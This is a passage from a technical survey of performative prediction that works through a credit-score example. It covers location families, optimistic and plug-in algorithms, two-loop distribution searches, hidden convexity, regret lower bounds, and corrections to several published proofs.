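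Kehrenberg and colleagues classify problems by how much the deployer knows about the distribution map. A deployer with a good simulator of the population can find a near-optimal model without deploying anything. The methods in this section assume that the deployer knows only the form of the response and has to learn its size from real people.

### Location families

In a **location family**, deploying a model shifts every data point by the same amount, and that amount is linear in the model's parameters:

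z = z₀ + μᵀθ, with z₀ drawn from a base distribution D₀.

If the model has d parameters and each data point has m entries, μ is a d × m matrix. The deployer doesn't know μ, but Jagadeesan and colleagues assume it knows D₀, for example from records that predate any model.

Each borrower either repays or defaults, but a group's repayment rate can shift by a quarter of a point. When the agency writes its loss as ½ + ½θ² − zθ, the expected loss depends on the borrowers only through that rate, so the methods below also work for the score example.

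Jagadeesan and colleagues derive a location family from applicants who change their features to get a better score. The model gives an applicant with features x the score θᵀx. Changing the features to x′ costs the applicant ½(x′ − x)ᵀΛ(x′ − x), where the matrix Λ sets how expensive each change is. The applicant chooses x′ to maximise the new score minus this cost. At the best choice, the gain from a small further change equals its cost, so θ = Λ(x′ − x), and

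x′ = x + Λ⁻¹θ.

The shift is linear in θ, with μ = Λ⁻¹. Suppose the model gives each of two features a weight of 0.4, and Λ is diagonal with entries 2 and 10. Every applicant then raises the first feature by 0.2 and the second by 0.04.

The original features x don't affect the size of the shift. An applicant with an excellent record makes the same effort as one with a poor record, because each extra point of score is worth the same to both. If only a pass mark mattered, applicants just below it would make most of the effort, and the result would not be a location family. Changing their features must also be equally hard for all applicants. If the difficulty varies, the average features still shift linearly, but the features also become more or less spread out. Miller and colleagues study a wider class, *location-scale families*, in which the spread can also change linearly with θ.

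The labels can shift instead of the features. Miller and colleagues give the example of an election forecast, where predicting a large margin discourages people from voting. The margin is y = g(x) + μᵀθ + noise, where x is past polling data. If the forecast is θᵀx, its error is g(x) + (μ − x)ᵀθ + noise. This is linear in θ, so the expected squared error is convex in θ however strongly voters react.

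### An optimistic algorithm

With real samples, the deployer can only narrow μ down to a set of plausible values. Jagadeesan and colleagues adapt LinUCB, a standard bandit algorithm for rewards that are linear in the action. In their version the risk can have almost any shape, and only the data shift has to be linear. The deployer starts with every μ up to some known size M, and each round has four steps:

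1. For every model θ, calculate the lowest expected loss that any plausible μ allows.
2. Deploy the model for which this value is lowest.
3. Average the data from the m₀ people in the round, and re-estimate μ by least squares from all rounds so far.
4. Keep as plausible every μ close enough to the estimate μ̂, measured by ‖Σₜ^(1/2)(μ̂ − μ)‖ < r.

Here Σₜ is the sum of θᵢθᵢᵀ over the models deployed so far, plus a small constant matrix. It makes the plausible set narrow in directions that the deployer has tried often and wide in the others. The radius is

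r = [M + √(8m + 8 log T + 2d log(1 + Tm₀/d))] / √m₀.

The printed algorithm has 8m₀ where the proof has 8m. With 8m₀, r never falls below √8, however many people each round includes.

In the score example, the lowest plausible loss always comes from the largest plausible μ. The optimal score for a given μ is 0.3/(1 − 2μ), or 1 if μ is above 0.35. Suppose the agency has 100 borrowers per round for 10,000 rounds and knows at the start only that μ is at most 0.5 in size. If its estimate of μ stays close to 0.25, it publishes roughly these scores:

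| Round | Largest plausible μ | Score published | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 120 | 0.35 or more | 1 | 0.04 |
| 360 | 0.313 | 0.80 | 0.010 |
| 1,670 | 0.285 | 0.70 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 0.266 | 0.64 | 0.0004 |

Total regret is about 22, compared with 100 for an agency that stays at the stable score of 0.4. With the misprinted radius it would be about 108. The phased elimination algorithm from the previous section, with the same number of borrowers, can't rule out any scores in the first 5,790 rounds.

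The radius is still very conservative. With one borrower per round, the largest plausible μ stays above 0.35 for about 11,000 rounds, so an agency with 10,000 rounds publishes a score of 1 nearly every time. Its total regret is about 400, four times the regret of staying at 0.4.

### Why the loss need not be convex

Theorem 4 of Jagadeesan and colleagues bounds the expected regret of this algorithm by an amount of order

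√(T/m₀) · max(L_z, 1) · max(d, √(dm)),

up to logarithmic factors. As before, L_z is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the data. The theorem puts no condition on how the loss depends on θ, so the performative risk may have many local minima or even jumps.

The proof bounds the excess risk of the deployed model θₜ by comparing that model's loss on two datasets. Suppose the true μ is in the plausible set. Then the optimum's lowest plausible loss is no higher than its true loss, and the lowest plausible loss of θₜ is no higher than the optimum's. The excess risk of θₜ is therefore at most the gap between its true loss and its loss under some plausible μ̃. The two datasets differ only by a shift of (μ − μ̃)ᵀθₜ, so this gap is at most L_z times the length of that shift.

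So a deployed model can have a high excess risk only if its shift is still uncertain, and deploying it then reduces that uncertainty. At the extreme, a score of 0 causes no shift, so the agency already knows its risk exactly, and the algorithm would publish it only if it were optimal. In general, the squared uncertainties about the deployed models add up to at most about r²d log T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the uncertainties then add up to at most about r√(dT log T), which gives the theorem.

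The number of parameters multiplies the bound instead of entering the exponent of T. With 17 parameters and at most 17 data entries, the bound on average regret is 17/√T, leaving out constants and logarithms. It falls to 0.1 after about 29,000 deployments. With the zooming bound, reaching 0.1 could take 10¹⁹ deployments. In the score example, regret grows more slowly than √T because the risk curve is flat near its minimum, so an error of w in μ adds about 1.4w² to the risk.

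Because μ describes the borrowers and not the loss, the agency can also change its loss without starting again. If it had to pay the fee of 0.02 for scores above 0.55, it could use the same estimate of μ to work out that the best score was now 0.55. However, each round requires minimising over all models and all plausible values of μ, and there may be no fast way to do this when there are many parameters and the loss is non-convex.

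### Estimating first and optimising afterwards

Miller and colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler two-stage method. The deployer first estimates the shift from trial deployments, then finds the model that would be best if the estimate were exactly right. Control engineers call this *certainty equivalence*. The deployer doesn't need to know the base distribution, because deploying θ = 0 produces samples from it.

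Suppose the agency gives 1,000 borrowers a score of 0 and another 1,000 a score of 1. It estimates the base rate from the first group and μ from the difference between the two groups. The score it then calculates has a standard error of about 0.04, so its excess risk averages about 0.0004. By comparison, telling 0.4 and 0.6 apart by their average losses took about 5,000 borrowers under each.

The guarantee requires the performative risk to be strongly convex and the optimum to lie within a known distance of the origin. Strong convexity makes the excess risk proportional to the square of the estimation error, so it shrinks as 1/n with n samples rather than 1/√n. A deployer can then stop searching after about √T rounds. Jagadeesan and colleagues convert the result into a regret of order √T·(d + m). They say it isn't directly comparable with their own bound, because their algorithm knows the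 base distribution from the start but covers far more loss functions.

### Constraints on the model

Rules on fairness, safety or financial risk limit which models many deployers can use. Yan and Cao (2023), in *Zero-Regret Performative Prediction Under Inequality Constraints*, study location families when the model must satisfy conditions g(θ) ≤ 0 that the deployer knows in advance. They measure regret against the best model that satisfies the conditions. They also add up g(θₜ) over the rounds to get a total violation, so a round in which g(θₜ) is below zero can cancel out a round in which it is above zero.

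Their method follows the slope of the performative risk, which in a location family is

∇PR(θ) = E[∇_θ ℓ + A∇_z ℓ],

where A, a d × m matrix, is the same as μ above. In the score example, the first term is θ − (0.3 + 0.25θ), the slope when the borrowers' behaviour is held fixed. The second is −0.25θ, the effect of the score on repayment. They add up to 0.5θ − 0.3, which is zero at 0.6. A method that used only the first term would stop at 0.4.

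The deployer begins by deploying θ = 0 to n people, whose data stand in for the base distribution from then on. In each later round it does the following:

1. Deploy θₜ to one person and a randomly perturbed model, θₜ + uₜ, to another.
2. Use the difference between the two people's data, which on average is the shift caused by uₜ, to update the estimate of A.
3. Estimate the slope from the stored base data and the current estimate of A, and move θ downhill.
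4. Raise a penalty λ for each condition that θₜ breaks, and lower it for each condition that θₜ satisfies with room to spare.

This is a *primal-dual* method because it updates both the model and the penalties. If a regulator capped the score at 0.5, the risk would still be falling at the cap, by 0.05 per unit of score. The penalty would rise to about 0.05, enough to cancel that slope and hold the score near the cap.

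The derivative-free methods discussed earlier must estimate the slope again at every step. Here A is the same in every round, so data from all rounds go into one estimate of A, and its squared error shrinks as 1/t.

Yan and Cao prove a regret of order √T + T/n and a total violation of order √T + T^(3/4)/√n. Both are of order √T if n is at least √T, which brings the number of people to at least √T + 2T. The proof has a gap, because it uses an inequality that holds only when θₜ satisfies the conditions. With the cap at 0.5, for example, a score of 0.52 has a lower risk than the best permitted score, although the inequality implies that it can't. If some model satisfies every condition by a margin, counting the penalty for the violation along with the risk repairs the argument without changing the rate.

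The theorem also assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the data as well as in θ, and that these curvatures outweigh the interaction between the two. Squared error with a single score narrowly fails this condition. Both of the paper's simulations also fail it, because one uses squared error on several features and the other uses a loss that is linear in the data. The proof needs the assumption mainly to show that the performative risk is strongly convex, which is still true in the first simulation.

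That simulation has ten linked regression tasks with three parameters each, and requires linked tasks to have similar parameters. The other divides an investment among ten assets whose returns depend on how much the investor buys. It allows at most 30% in any one asset and also limits the portfolio's risk and trading costs. Each simulation has a million rounds and 1,000 initial samples. Yan and Cao test sensitivities of 1 and 10 and average the results over 100 runs. Average regret falls to around a thousandth of its first-round value, close to the result for a version given A from the start. A version designed to find a stable model does worse at a sensitivity of 1, and at 10 its average regret levels off instead of falling. Average constraint violation goes to zero or below.

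### The perturbed models are left out of the regret

These results count only half of the deployments. Each round deploys both θₜ and θₜ + uₜ, and a real person receives the second, but Yan and Cao's regret and violation include only θₜ.

The omission changes the rate at which total regret grows, because the perturbations never get smaller and so add regret in proportion to the number of rounds. If the perturbations to each of the d parameters have mean zero and variance κ, strong convexity with constant γ means that the perturbed model's risk is on average at least γκd/2 higher than that of θₜ. In the score example, perturbing the score by 0.1 up or down adds 0.0025 per round, or 2,500 over a million rounds.

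The simulations use much larger perturbations, with a variance of 1 for each parameter. In the regression tasks, a perturbed deployment adds 15.5 to the expected loss at a sensitivity of 1 and 65 at a sensitivity of 10, while unavoidable noise in the outcomes contributes 5. In the investment example, each holding must lie between 0 and 30%, and the chance that all ten perturbed holdings do so is less than one in a billion.

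One likely remedy is to perturb the model only in the first √T rounds. The squared error in A would then be of order 1/√T for the rest of the run, which adds up to √T over T rounds, the most the proof allows. The perturbed deployments would also add only about √T to the regret. The theorem as stated doesn't cover this remedy, because it requires perturbations of the same size in every round.

### When the assumed form is wrong

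All the guarantees so far depend on the response being linear, but models of human behaviour are rarely exact. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study how much a wrong model of the response worsens performance. In their method, the deployer chooses a family of possible distribution maps, deploys a varied set of models, and picks the map in the family that best fits the resulting data. The deployer then calculates the model that would be optimal under that map, which takes computing time but no further data.

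The family can have any form. One example is a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which the outcome matches the prediction with probability β and otherwise follows the pattern seen before any model existed. The deployer then only has to estimate β.

They separate two sources of error. The *misspecification error* is the largest gap, over all models, between the true performative risk and the risk according to the best map in the family. It stays the same however much data the deployer collects. The *statistical error* is the largest gap between the risk under that best map and the risk under the map the deployer actually fitted. It shrinks as 1/√n for a broad class of problems. Their main theorem is

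PR(chosen model) − PR(θ_PO) ≤ 2 × (misspecification error + statistical error).

The proof takes one step. The two errors together limit the gap between any model's calculated risk and its true risk. The chosen model can therefore look better than it is by at most that limit, and the optimum can look worse than it is by at most the same amount.

For the score example, suppose the agency tries scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 on an unlimited number of borrowers. It then fits one of three formulas for the repayment rate, of which only the first is right:

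| Formula | Best fit for b | Misspecification error | Score chosen | Excess risk | Regret over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + bθ | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.32 + bθ | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.571 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| 0.3 + bθ² | 0.3125 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.04 | 400 |

The regret column counts only regret after the trial deployments. The second agency has a slightly wrong base rate, perhaps because its records are out of date. The third has the right base rate but assumes that repayment speeds up as the score rises. Both agencies' regret grows in proportion to time, because neither will ever move to 0.6. Staying at the stable score of 0.4 would give a regret of 100 over the same period, so the second agency's formula is far better than retraining and the third's is far worse.

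The theorem's bounds are much looser than these results, allowing an excess risk of 0.02 for the second formula and 0.125 for the third. Lin and Zrnic also give a version of the theorem for a population in which a fraction p behaves in ways the model doesn't describe. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the excess risk due to misspecification is at most 4p, so the bound allows an excess of 0.08 even when only 2% of people behave in these ways.

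A location family can also fail to capture any of the data's response to the model. In the earlier example, the data have a fixed mean μ and a standard deviation of εθ, so a deployer who fits a linear shift concludes that the model has no effect and chooses μ, the stable model. If μ and ε are both 1, the expected loss is 0.5, twice that of the optimum.

### When a wrong model is still worth using

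A search that assumes no particular form has no misspecification error, but Lin and Zrnic give its excess risk after n samples as n^(−1/(d+1)). Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a slightly slower rate of n^(−1/(d+2)), where d is the zooming dimension. Ignoring constants, the slower rate falls below the second formula's bound of 0.02 only after 50^(d+2) samples, which is 125,000 if d is 1 and about 10³² if d is 17. With many parameters, a slightly wrong model can therefore be the better choice for as long as anyone would run the system. Lin and Zrnic report that numerical tests agree with their theory.

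*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) bounds the distance between the chosen model itself and the optimum when the family of maps is wrong, provided that either the true or the calculated risk is strongly convex. The paper recommends assuming strong convexity of the calculated risk, because the deployer can check this without knowing the true risk. The misspecification error disappears from the bound when the family contains the true map.

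Large errors are often easy to notice. The agency with the third formula expects 61% of borrowers to repay at a score of 1 and sees 55%. With 1,000 borrowers, this gap is about four times the standard error. The agency with the second formula expects 44.6% at its chosen score and sees 44.3%. It would need about 120,000 borrowers for this gap to reach twice the standard error.

An agency that runs the optimistic algorithm with the wrong base rate of 0.32 may never notice the error, even if it keeps refitting. Over time, most of its data come from the score it currently publishes, which settles at 0.56. At that score, its formula predicts that 44% of borrowers will repay, and 44% do. The fitted slope is 0.214 instead of 0.25, but the new data are consistent with it, so the agency keeps losing 0.0004 per round.

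## Searching over the data distributions that models induce

A plug-in method needs a formula for how people respond to a model. Chen and colleagues assume instead that the deployer knows what kind of distribution the data follow, but not how the model changes it. They write φ for the parameters of that distribution and φ(θ) for the value that model θ induces. For borrowers who either repay or default, φ is the repayment rate. Their method searches for the best φ instead of the best θ, because the performative risk can be convex in φ even when it isn't convex in θ.

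### Changing the variable

Suppose a shop sets one price, θ, and a customer buys if the price is below the most they would pay. If that limit follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the share of customers who buy is φ = e^(−θ). The shop's loss is minus its revenue, so the performative risk is −θe^(−θ), which is convex in θ for prices below 2 and concave for prices above 2. Since θ = −ln φ, the risk can also be written as φ ln φ, which is convex in φ everywhere. It is lowest when about 37% of customers buy, at a price of 1.

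The same method doesn't help in the score example, because the repayment rate there rises in a straight line with the score, and stretching or shifting an axis can't change whether a curve is convex. The method can help only when the response is curved.

### The published examples

Chen and colleagues give five examples in which, they say, the risk is convex in φ but not in θ. If x is a known feature and the revenue example has a single good, the five risks work out as follows:

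| Data and loss | Performative risk | Convex in θ? | Convex in φ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin with φ = θ², squared error | (1 + x²)θ² − 2xθ³ | not if x > 0.17 | no |
| Demand with mean φ = √θ, minus revenue | −θ√θ | no | no |
| Coin with φ = θ², minus squared error | 2xθ³ − (1 + x²)θ² | no | yes |
| Normal data with mean φ = √θ, loss (θz)² | θ²(σ² + θ) | yes | yes |
| Uniform data from 0 to φ = θ², squared error | x²θ² − xθ³ + θ⁴/3 | no | no |

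Only the coin with minus squared error has the claimed property. The outcome is 1 with probability θ², and the model predicts θx, where x lies between 0 and 1. In terms of φ = θ², the risk is 2xφ^(3/2) − (1 + x²)φ, which is convex. However, the minus sign means that larger errors give a lower loss. When x is 1, the models θ = 0 and θ = 1 both predict perfectly, because the outcome is always 0 under the first and always 1 under the second. The model that minimizes the risk is instead θ = 2/3, which has the highest squared error of any model, 0.296. With ordinary squared error, the risk is concave in φ, so a convex search over φ has no guarantee of finding the best model.

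In the normal example, the risk has second derivative 2σ² + 6θ. This is positive because θ must be nonnegative for √θ to be defined, so the risk is already convex in the model. The uniform example uses minus squared error, but its derivation drops the minus sign. Restoring the sign makes the risk convex in φ when x is at least 8/9, again for a loss that rewards errors. Demand in the revenue example rises with the price, and the shop above is a working version of that example.

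### The two loops

The deployer can't choose φ directly, because it doesn't know which model induces which distribution. Chen and colleagues therefore use one search inside another. The outer loop looks for the best distribution, starting each of its T steps from the current φ:

1. Draw a random direction u and set two targets, φ + δu and φ − δu.
2. Run the inner loop on each target to find a model that roughly induces it.
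3. Deploy each of these two models to one person and record the loss.
4. Multiply the difference between the losses by d_Φ/2δ, where d_Φ is the number of distribution parameters. This estimates the slope along u, and φ then moves a small step downhill.

The inner loop measures its progress by the **KL divergence**, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If the target is a purchase rate of 50% and the actual rate is 60%, the divergence is 0.020. For each target, the inner loop starts at θ = 0 and takes S steps:

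1. Deploy two models, slightly to either side of the current one in a random direction, to N_KL people each.
2. From each group's data, estimate the KL divergence between the target and the distribution that the model induced.
3. Use the difference to estimate the slope, and move θ towards a lower divergence.

It returns the average of the models it passed through. Suppose the shop's outer loop is at a purchase rate of 40% and δ is 0.05. The inner loop has to find, by trial and error, a price at which 45% of customers buy (near 0.80) and one at which 35% buy (near 1.05). The risks at these prices are −0.359 and −0.367. The risk is lower at the second price, so the outer loop lowers its target rate towards 37%.

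### The assumptions

The shop example meets the method's formal conditions if the price stays within a range that excludes zero. Chen and colleagues call their conditions on the inner loop comparatively mild, but several are hard to justify for a real deployment:

- **The form of the data.** The deployer must know the distribution of the data up to the value of φ. This is easy if each customer either buys or doesn't, but much harder if the data include borrowers' incomes, debts and payment histories.
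- **The range of targets.** The outer loop keeps φ within a convex set, and some model has to induce every target in it. In the score example, no score leads to 70% repayment, so the agency would need to know this before setting targets.
- **Convex risk in φ.** The deployer can't check this condition in advance, because the risk as a function of φ depends on the unknown link between models and distributions.
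- **Convex KL divergence in θ.** This also depends on the unknown link. If the shop's sales per customer were normally distributed with mean e^(−θ) and a known variance, the condition would fail at prices where sales were below half the target.
- **Limited sensitivity of the likelihood.** A small change in θ must not change the logarithm of any outcome's probability too much. The coin with φ = θ² breaks this condition at θ = 0, where the inner loop starts and the divergence from any positive target is infinite.

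Chen and colleagues illustrate the convexity of the KL divergence with uniform data, but the divergence is infinite whenever the model induces a narrower range than the target. A further condition, that distributions with very different parameters differ noticeably, is easier to meet. When the parameter is a purchase rate, the distributions differ by as much as their parameters do.

The proof also requires that each distribution come from only one model, or that the inner loop return the best of the models that induce it. Chen and colleagues say in a footnote that having several models per distribution isn't a problem and can speed up the search. But suppose the shop also chooses how much stock to order, which customers don't see. Every stock level gives the same purchase rate, so the inner loop could return any of them, including one that loses a lot of money. Models with many parameters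 will often have this problem. For example, a smooth one-to-one function can't map 17 model parameters to a single repayment rate.

### Where the exponent comes from

Chen and colleagues state that, with high probability, regret over N people is at most of order

(d_Θ + d_Φ) · N_KL^(1/6) · N^(5/6),

up to logarithmic factors, where d_Θ is the number of model parameters. The numbers of parameters multiply the bound instead of entering the exponent, which is its main attraction over the zooming bound.

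The proof adds up two kinds of error. A person in the inner loop gets a model whose distribution is some distance from the target, and that distance is at most a constant times the square root of the KL divergence. The target itself may also be a poor one. If R_S is the inner loop's total KL divergence over S steps and R_T is the outer loop's regret over T steps, the average regret per person is at most of order

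√(R_S/S) + R_T/T.

Leaving out the numbers of parameters, the paper's Theorem 3 gives R_S/S of order 1/√S + √ε_KL, where ε_KL is the error in each KL estimate. Its Theorem 2 gives R_T/T of order 1/√T + √ε_LM, where ε_LM is the largest distance by which the inner loop may miss its target. If ε_KL is about 1/S, as the proof requires, the average regret is of order

S^(−1/4) + T^(−1/2) + √ε_LM.

Chen and colleagues take ε_LM to be about S^(−1/2), which makes the last term equal to the first. Setting T = √S then makes all three terms equal. The total number of deployments is proportional to S × T = S^(3/2), so the average regret falls as the number of deployments to the power −1/6. Each deployment in the inner loop reaches N_KL people, so the total regret is N_KL^(1/6) · N^(5/6).

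The mistake is in the choice of ε_LM. After S steps, S^(−1/2) bounds the KL divergence from the target, but Theorem 2 requires a bound on the distance between the parameters. In the example above, a divergence of 0.020 corresponds to a gap of 0.1 between the purchase rates. The paper's Lemma 3 converts a divergence into a distance by taking its square root, so ε_LM should be about S^(−1/4). The last term is then S^(−1/8), the best choice of T is S^(1/4), and the total becomes N_KL^(1/10) · N^(9/10).

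N_KL also has to grow with N. If it stays fixed, the error in the KL estimates never shrinks, and the bound becomes linear in N. Estimates based on n people usually have an error of order 1/√n, so an error of 1/S needs N_KL to be about S². Including this growth raises both exponents again:

| Derivation | Exponent of N if N_KL could stay fixed | Exponent with N_KL growing as S² | Factor in people to halve the average, with N_KL growing |
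|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 5/6 ≈ 0.833 | 13/14 ≈ 0.929 | 16,384 |
| With the distance corrected | 9/10 = 0.900 | 25/26 ≈ 0.962 | about 67 million |

The corrected guarantee, with exponent 25/26, is still sublinear. The zooming bound has the same exponent when the zooming dimension is 24, so the corrected guarantee has a better rate only when the dimension is higher than 24. If regret is summed over deployments instead of people, N_KL drops out of the average and the corrected exponent is 9/10.

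All of these exponents also assume that the outer loop's slope estimates are reliable. The outer loop estimates each slope by comparing two people's losses, so it has the noise problem described earlier for two-deployment gradients. Showing each of the two models to about 1/ε_LM people would control the noise, and this would add relatively few people because the inner loop already uses far more. The deployer could also calculate the expected loss without those deployments, because it knows the loss function and the approximate distribution.

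### People who serve only to hit a target

This method gives most people a model deployed only to see what data it produces. Suppose a deployer has a million people, uses 100 for each KL estimate, and has one parameter of each kind. The published settings give 1,857 steps for each inner search. Each outer step requires two inner searches with two deployments per inner step, so it uses 7,428 deployments and 742,800 people. Two more people supply the losses that determine the outer loop's next move. A million people are enough for about 1.3 outer steps, and a billion for about 13.

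Even these numbers are too low, because 100 customers are not enough for each estimate. The settings allow an error of about 0.0005 in the KL divergence. If the target purchase rate is 50% and the shop's true rate matches it exactly, chance differences among 100 customers still produce an estimated divergence of about 0.005 on average.

Every inner search also starts from θ = 0, although successive targets are close together. Starting from the last model found and keeping the records of earlier searches would both help. After trying a few hundred prices, the shop would know fairly well how its purchase rate depends on price, and could choose a price for a new target without another search. It would also have measured the revenue at each of those prices, so it might not need the outer loop.

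Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is likely to converge slowly. They suggest running the two deployments of each pair in parallel. This would save time, but the same number of people would still receive the trial models.

### The toy experiment

The paper's experiment compares the two-loop method with a zeroth-order search directly over θ, using the coin with minus squared error. According to the main text, both methods converge, and the two-loop method, shown in orange, is much faster on average. In the caption, however, orange is the direct search and blue is the two-loop method. If the caption is right, the direct search is faster.

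The test is also easier than the theory suggests. The plots cover θ from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.4 to 0.8. The risk has the form aθ³ − bθ², which is concave until θ = b/3a and reaches its minimum at twice that value. Because each range's upper end is twice its lower end, the risk is either convex or decreasing over the whole range, whatever the features are. In the first range it always decreases, so a search only has to raise θ until it reaches 0.4. A direct search can't get stuck at a false minimum in either range. The example also has only one parameter and a loss that rewards errors.

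### Searching over θ without the inner loop

If the link between θ and φ is smooth and one-to-one, the deployer may not need to aim for particular distributions. For one parameter, the slope of the risk in θ is its slope in φ multiplied by φ′(θ). When φ′(θ) is never zero, the two slopes are zero at the same places, so if the risk is convex in φ, any point where its slope in θ is zero is a minimum. If the shop starts at a price of 3, where the risk is concave in the price, following the slope downhill still leads it to lower the price.

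Optimisation researchers call this property *hidden convexity*. Fatkhullin, He and Hu (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity*, proved that gradient methods can reach the global optimum without knowing the change of variable. The proof requires that clearly different models never give nearly the same φ. The coin with φ = θ² fails this condition near θ = 0, where φ′(θ) is zero. The slope of its risk is also zero there, so a gradient method that started at 0 would never move, even though 0 is a local maximum of the risk.

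Their result assumes that the learner can get an unbiased estimate of the gradient from each sample, which is usually not possible in performative prediction. In *Online Learning on Hidden-Convex Losses via Algorithmic Equivalence*, Barakat, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) study a learner that sees only one loss value per round. They show that the one-deployment method described earlier has expected regret of order T^(3/4), the same as when the loss is convex in θ. The theorem assumes exact loss values, but the proof uses only that they are bounded and correct on average, so the result should also hold when each round measures the loss on one new person. Regret over people would then grow as N^(3/4), more slowly than any of the rates for the two-loop method.

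This guarantee requires the risk to be smooth and the function that turns φ back into θ to have bounded derivatives, which again excludes θ = 0 for the coin. With several parameters, the curvature of the change of variable must also satisfy a compatibility condition. Barakat and colleagues construct a case that violates this condition, in which gradient descent has linear regret even with exact gradients. In that case an opponent changes the loss every round to drive the learner in a loop, which a fixed performative risk can't do.

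A smooth one-to-one link doesn't guarantee a fast search either. Fatkhullin and colleagues cite a function with hidden convexity and a single minimum. From a particular starting point, the number of steps any descent method needs to lower the function's value by 75% grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

Most recent work on performative prediction takes other approaches. Lee and Zrnic's regret bounds still require the risk to be convex in θ, but they show that this condition is easier to meet when part of the data doesn't react to the model. If the feedback coefficient in the score example were 0.6, the risk would be concave, but it would become convex again if at least a sixth of borrowers ignored the score. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* doesn't require the data to follow a known form and allows mixtures and heavy-tailed distributions,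 but it has the weaker goal of finding a point where the risk is locally flat.

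## Lower limits on regret, and not knowing how strong the shift is

Some regret is unavoidable for any algorithm. To prove this, it is enough to find a problem on which every algorithm does badly. In the simplest one, the borrowers' records are useless. Suppose an agency's loss is one point for each default, regardless of the accuracy of its predictions. Let z now be 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, so that ℓ(z; θ) = z, and let z equal 1 with probability m(θ), where m can be any function with a slope of at most ε. Changing the default rate from p to q moves a probability of |p − q| by one unit, so the sensitivity of this distribution map is at most ε. The performative risk is m(θ).

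After deploying θ, the agency can still calculate every other model's loss on the same borrowers, but each of those losses equals m(θ). The records contain no more information than the average loss, so any algorithm that uses the records becomes an ordinary bandit algorithm. Lower bounds for bandits therefore also apply to performative prediction.

### A dip that could be anywhere

Suppose half of borrowers default under every score, except that the rate dips by Δ somewhere. With a slope of at most ε, the dip is at least 2Δ/ε wide, so there are about ε/(2Δ) places to look. Telling a default rate of ½ − Δ from ½ takes on the order of 1/Δ² borrowers, so the whole search takes on the order of ε/Δ³. An agency with fewer borrowers than this will often miss the dip and lose Δ per round. The worst case is a dip that takes all T rounds to find, which makes Δ about (ε/T)^(1/3) and the regret about

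TΔ = ε^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

With d parameters there are about (ε/Δ)ᵈ places to look, and the same calculation gives ε^(d/(d+2)) · T^((d+1)/(d+2)).

*Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant* (Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu, 2011) proves this floor for every strategy when T is large enough. The paper gives a constant of 0.15, but the last step of the proof drops a factor of one quarter, so the proof supports only about 0.037. With ε = 0.25 and 10,000 rounds, the guaranteed minimum regret is about 11. The theorem allows any losses between 0 and 1, but the floor also holds when losses can only be 0 or 1, as with defaults. An algorithm that beat the floor on all such losses could also beat it on any loss y between 0 and 1, by replacing y with the result of a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability y.

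The phased elimination algorithm of Jagadeesan and colleagues has an upper bound with the same powers of T and ε as the lower bound, so the algorithm can't be improved much in the worst case. Their bound uses the zooming dimension, while the lower bound uses the number of parameters. The lower bound can also be stated in terms of the zooming dimension if the dip depends on only k of the parameters and the risk rises steadily as the others move away from zero. The zooming dimension is then k, and finding the dip is as hard as it would be with k parameters. The exponent is therefore right for every whole-number zooming dimension.

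The argument also works without the odd loss. With the original loss from the score example, suppose that the repayment rate is θ/2 + 1/(8θ) for scores between 0.45 and 0.57 and constant on either side. Every score in that range has a risk of 0.375, and every other score has a higher risk. The repayment rate never changes by more than 0.12 per unit of score, so a sensitivity of 0.25 allows a small hidden rise in repayment anywhere in the range. The agency has to search for it as before, and its regret again grows as T^(2/3).

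### Linear shifts and sampling noise

If the default rate responds linearly to the model's parameters, the loss has no hidden dips. Suppose the default rate is ½ + μ₁θ₁ + … + μ_dθ_d, where every parameter is between −1 and 1 and each μ is either Δ or −Δ. The best model gives each parameter the opposite sign to its μ. Each wrong sign adds 2Δ to the loss in every round, and learning one sign takes about 1/Δ² borrowers. If Δ is a small multiple of 1/√T, the agency can't learn any of the signs reliably in T rounds. It gets a fixed share of the d signs wrong on average, so its regret is of order d√T.

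Regret also has a lower limit when people don't react to the model at all. Suppose that one model has a loss of 1 for each default and 0 for each repayment, and a second model has the reverse. The default rate is either 49.5% or 50.5%, and it doesn't depend on which model is in use. Each record shows the loss of both models, so there is no need to explore. The best rule is to use whichever model has done better so far, but its expected regret over 10,000 borrowers is still about 26. If the default rate's distance from 50% shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of borrowers, the regret grows as √T.

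| Problem | Floor | Upper bound, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Any shift with sensitivity ε | (εL_z)^(d/(d+2)) · T^((d+1)/(d+2)) | the same, times a power of 1 + C |
| Linear shift | d√T | √T times the larger of d and √(d × data entries) |
| Convex risk | d√T | d²√T, from an expected extension |
| No shift | √T | (1 + C)√T |

None of these hard problems needs a large C, the complexity of the loss, so they don't show whether the dependence on C is avoidable. For linear shifts, the upper and lower bounds match when each data point has no more entries than the model has parameters. For convex risks, they differ by a factor of d. These lower bounds are for the worst case, and regret can grow more slowly on easier problems such as the score example.

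### When the optimum is hard to compute

These floors count people, but computing time can be an obstacle even when the deployer knows exactly how people will respond. Take the loss ½‖θ‖² − θᵀz, with every parameter between −1 and 1. Let each data point be z = Aθ, where A is half the identity matrix plus a small multiple δ of a graph's Laplacian matrix. (The Laplacian satisfies θᵀLθ = Σ w_uv(θ_u − θ_v)², where w_uv is the weight of the link between points u and v of the graph.) The terms in ½‖θ‖² cancel, which leaves

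PR(θ) = −δ Σ w_uv(θ_u − θ_v)².

To minimise this, the deployer has to set every parameter to 1 or −1 so that the links between opposite signs have the largest possible total weight. This is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard, so it probably has no fast algorithm. The sensitivity can be arbitrarily close to one half, the threshold below which Miller and colleagues guarantee a convex risk for shifts like this one. Retraining still converges quickly here, but to θ = 0, the worst model.

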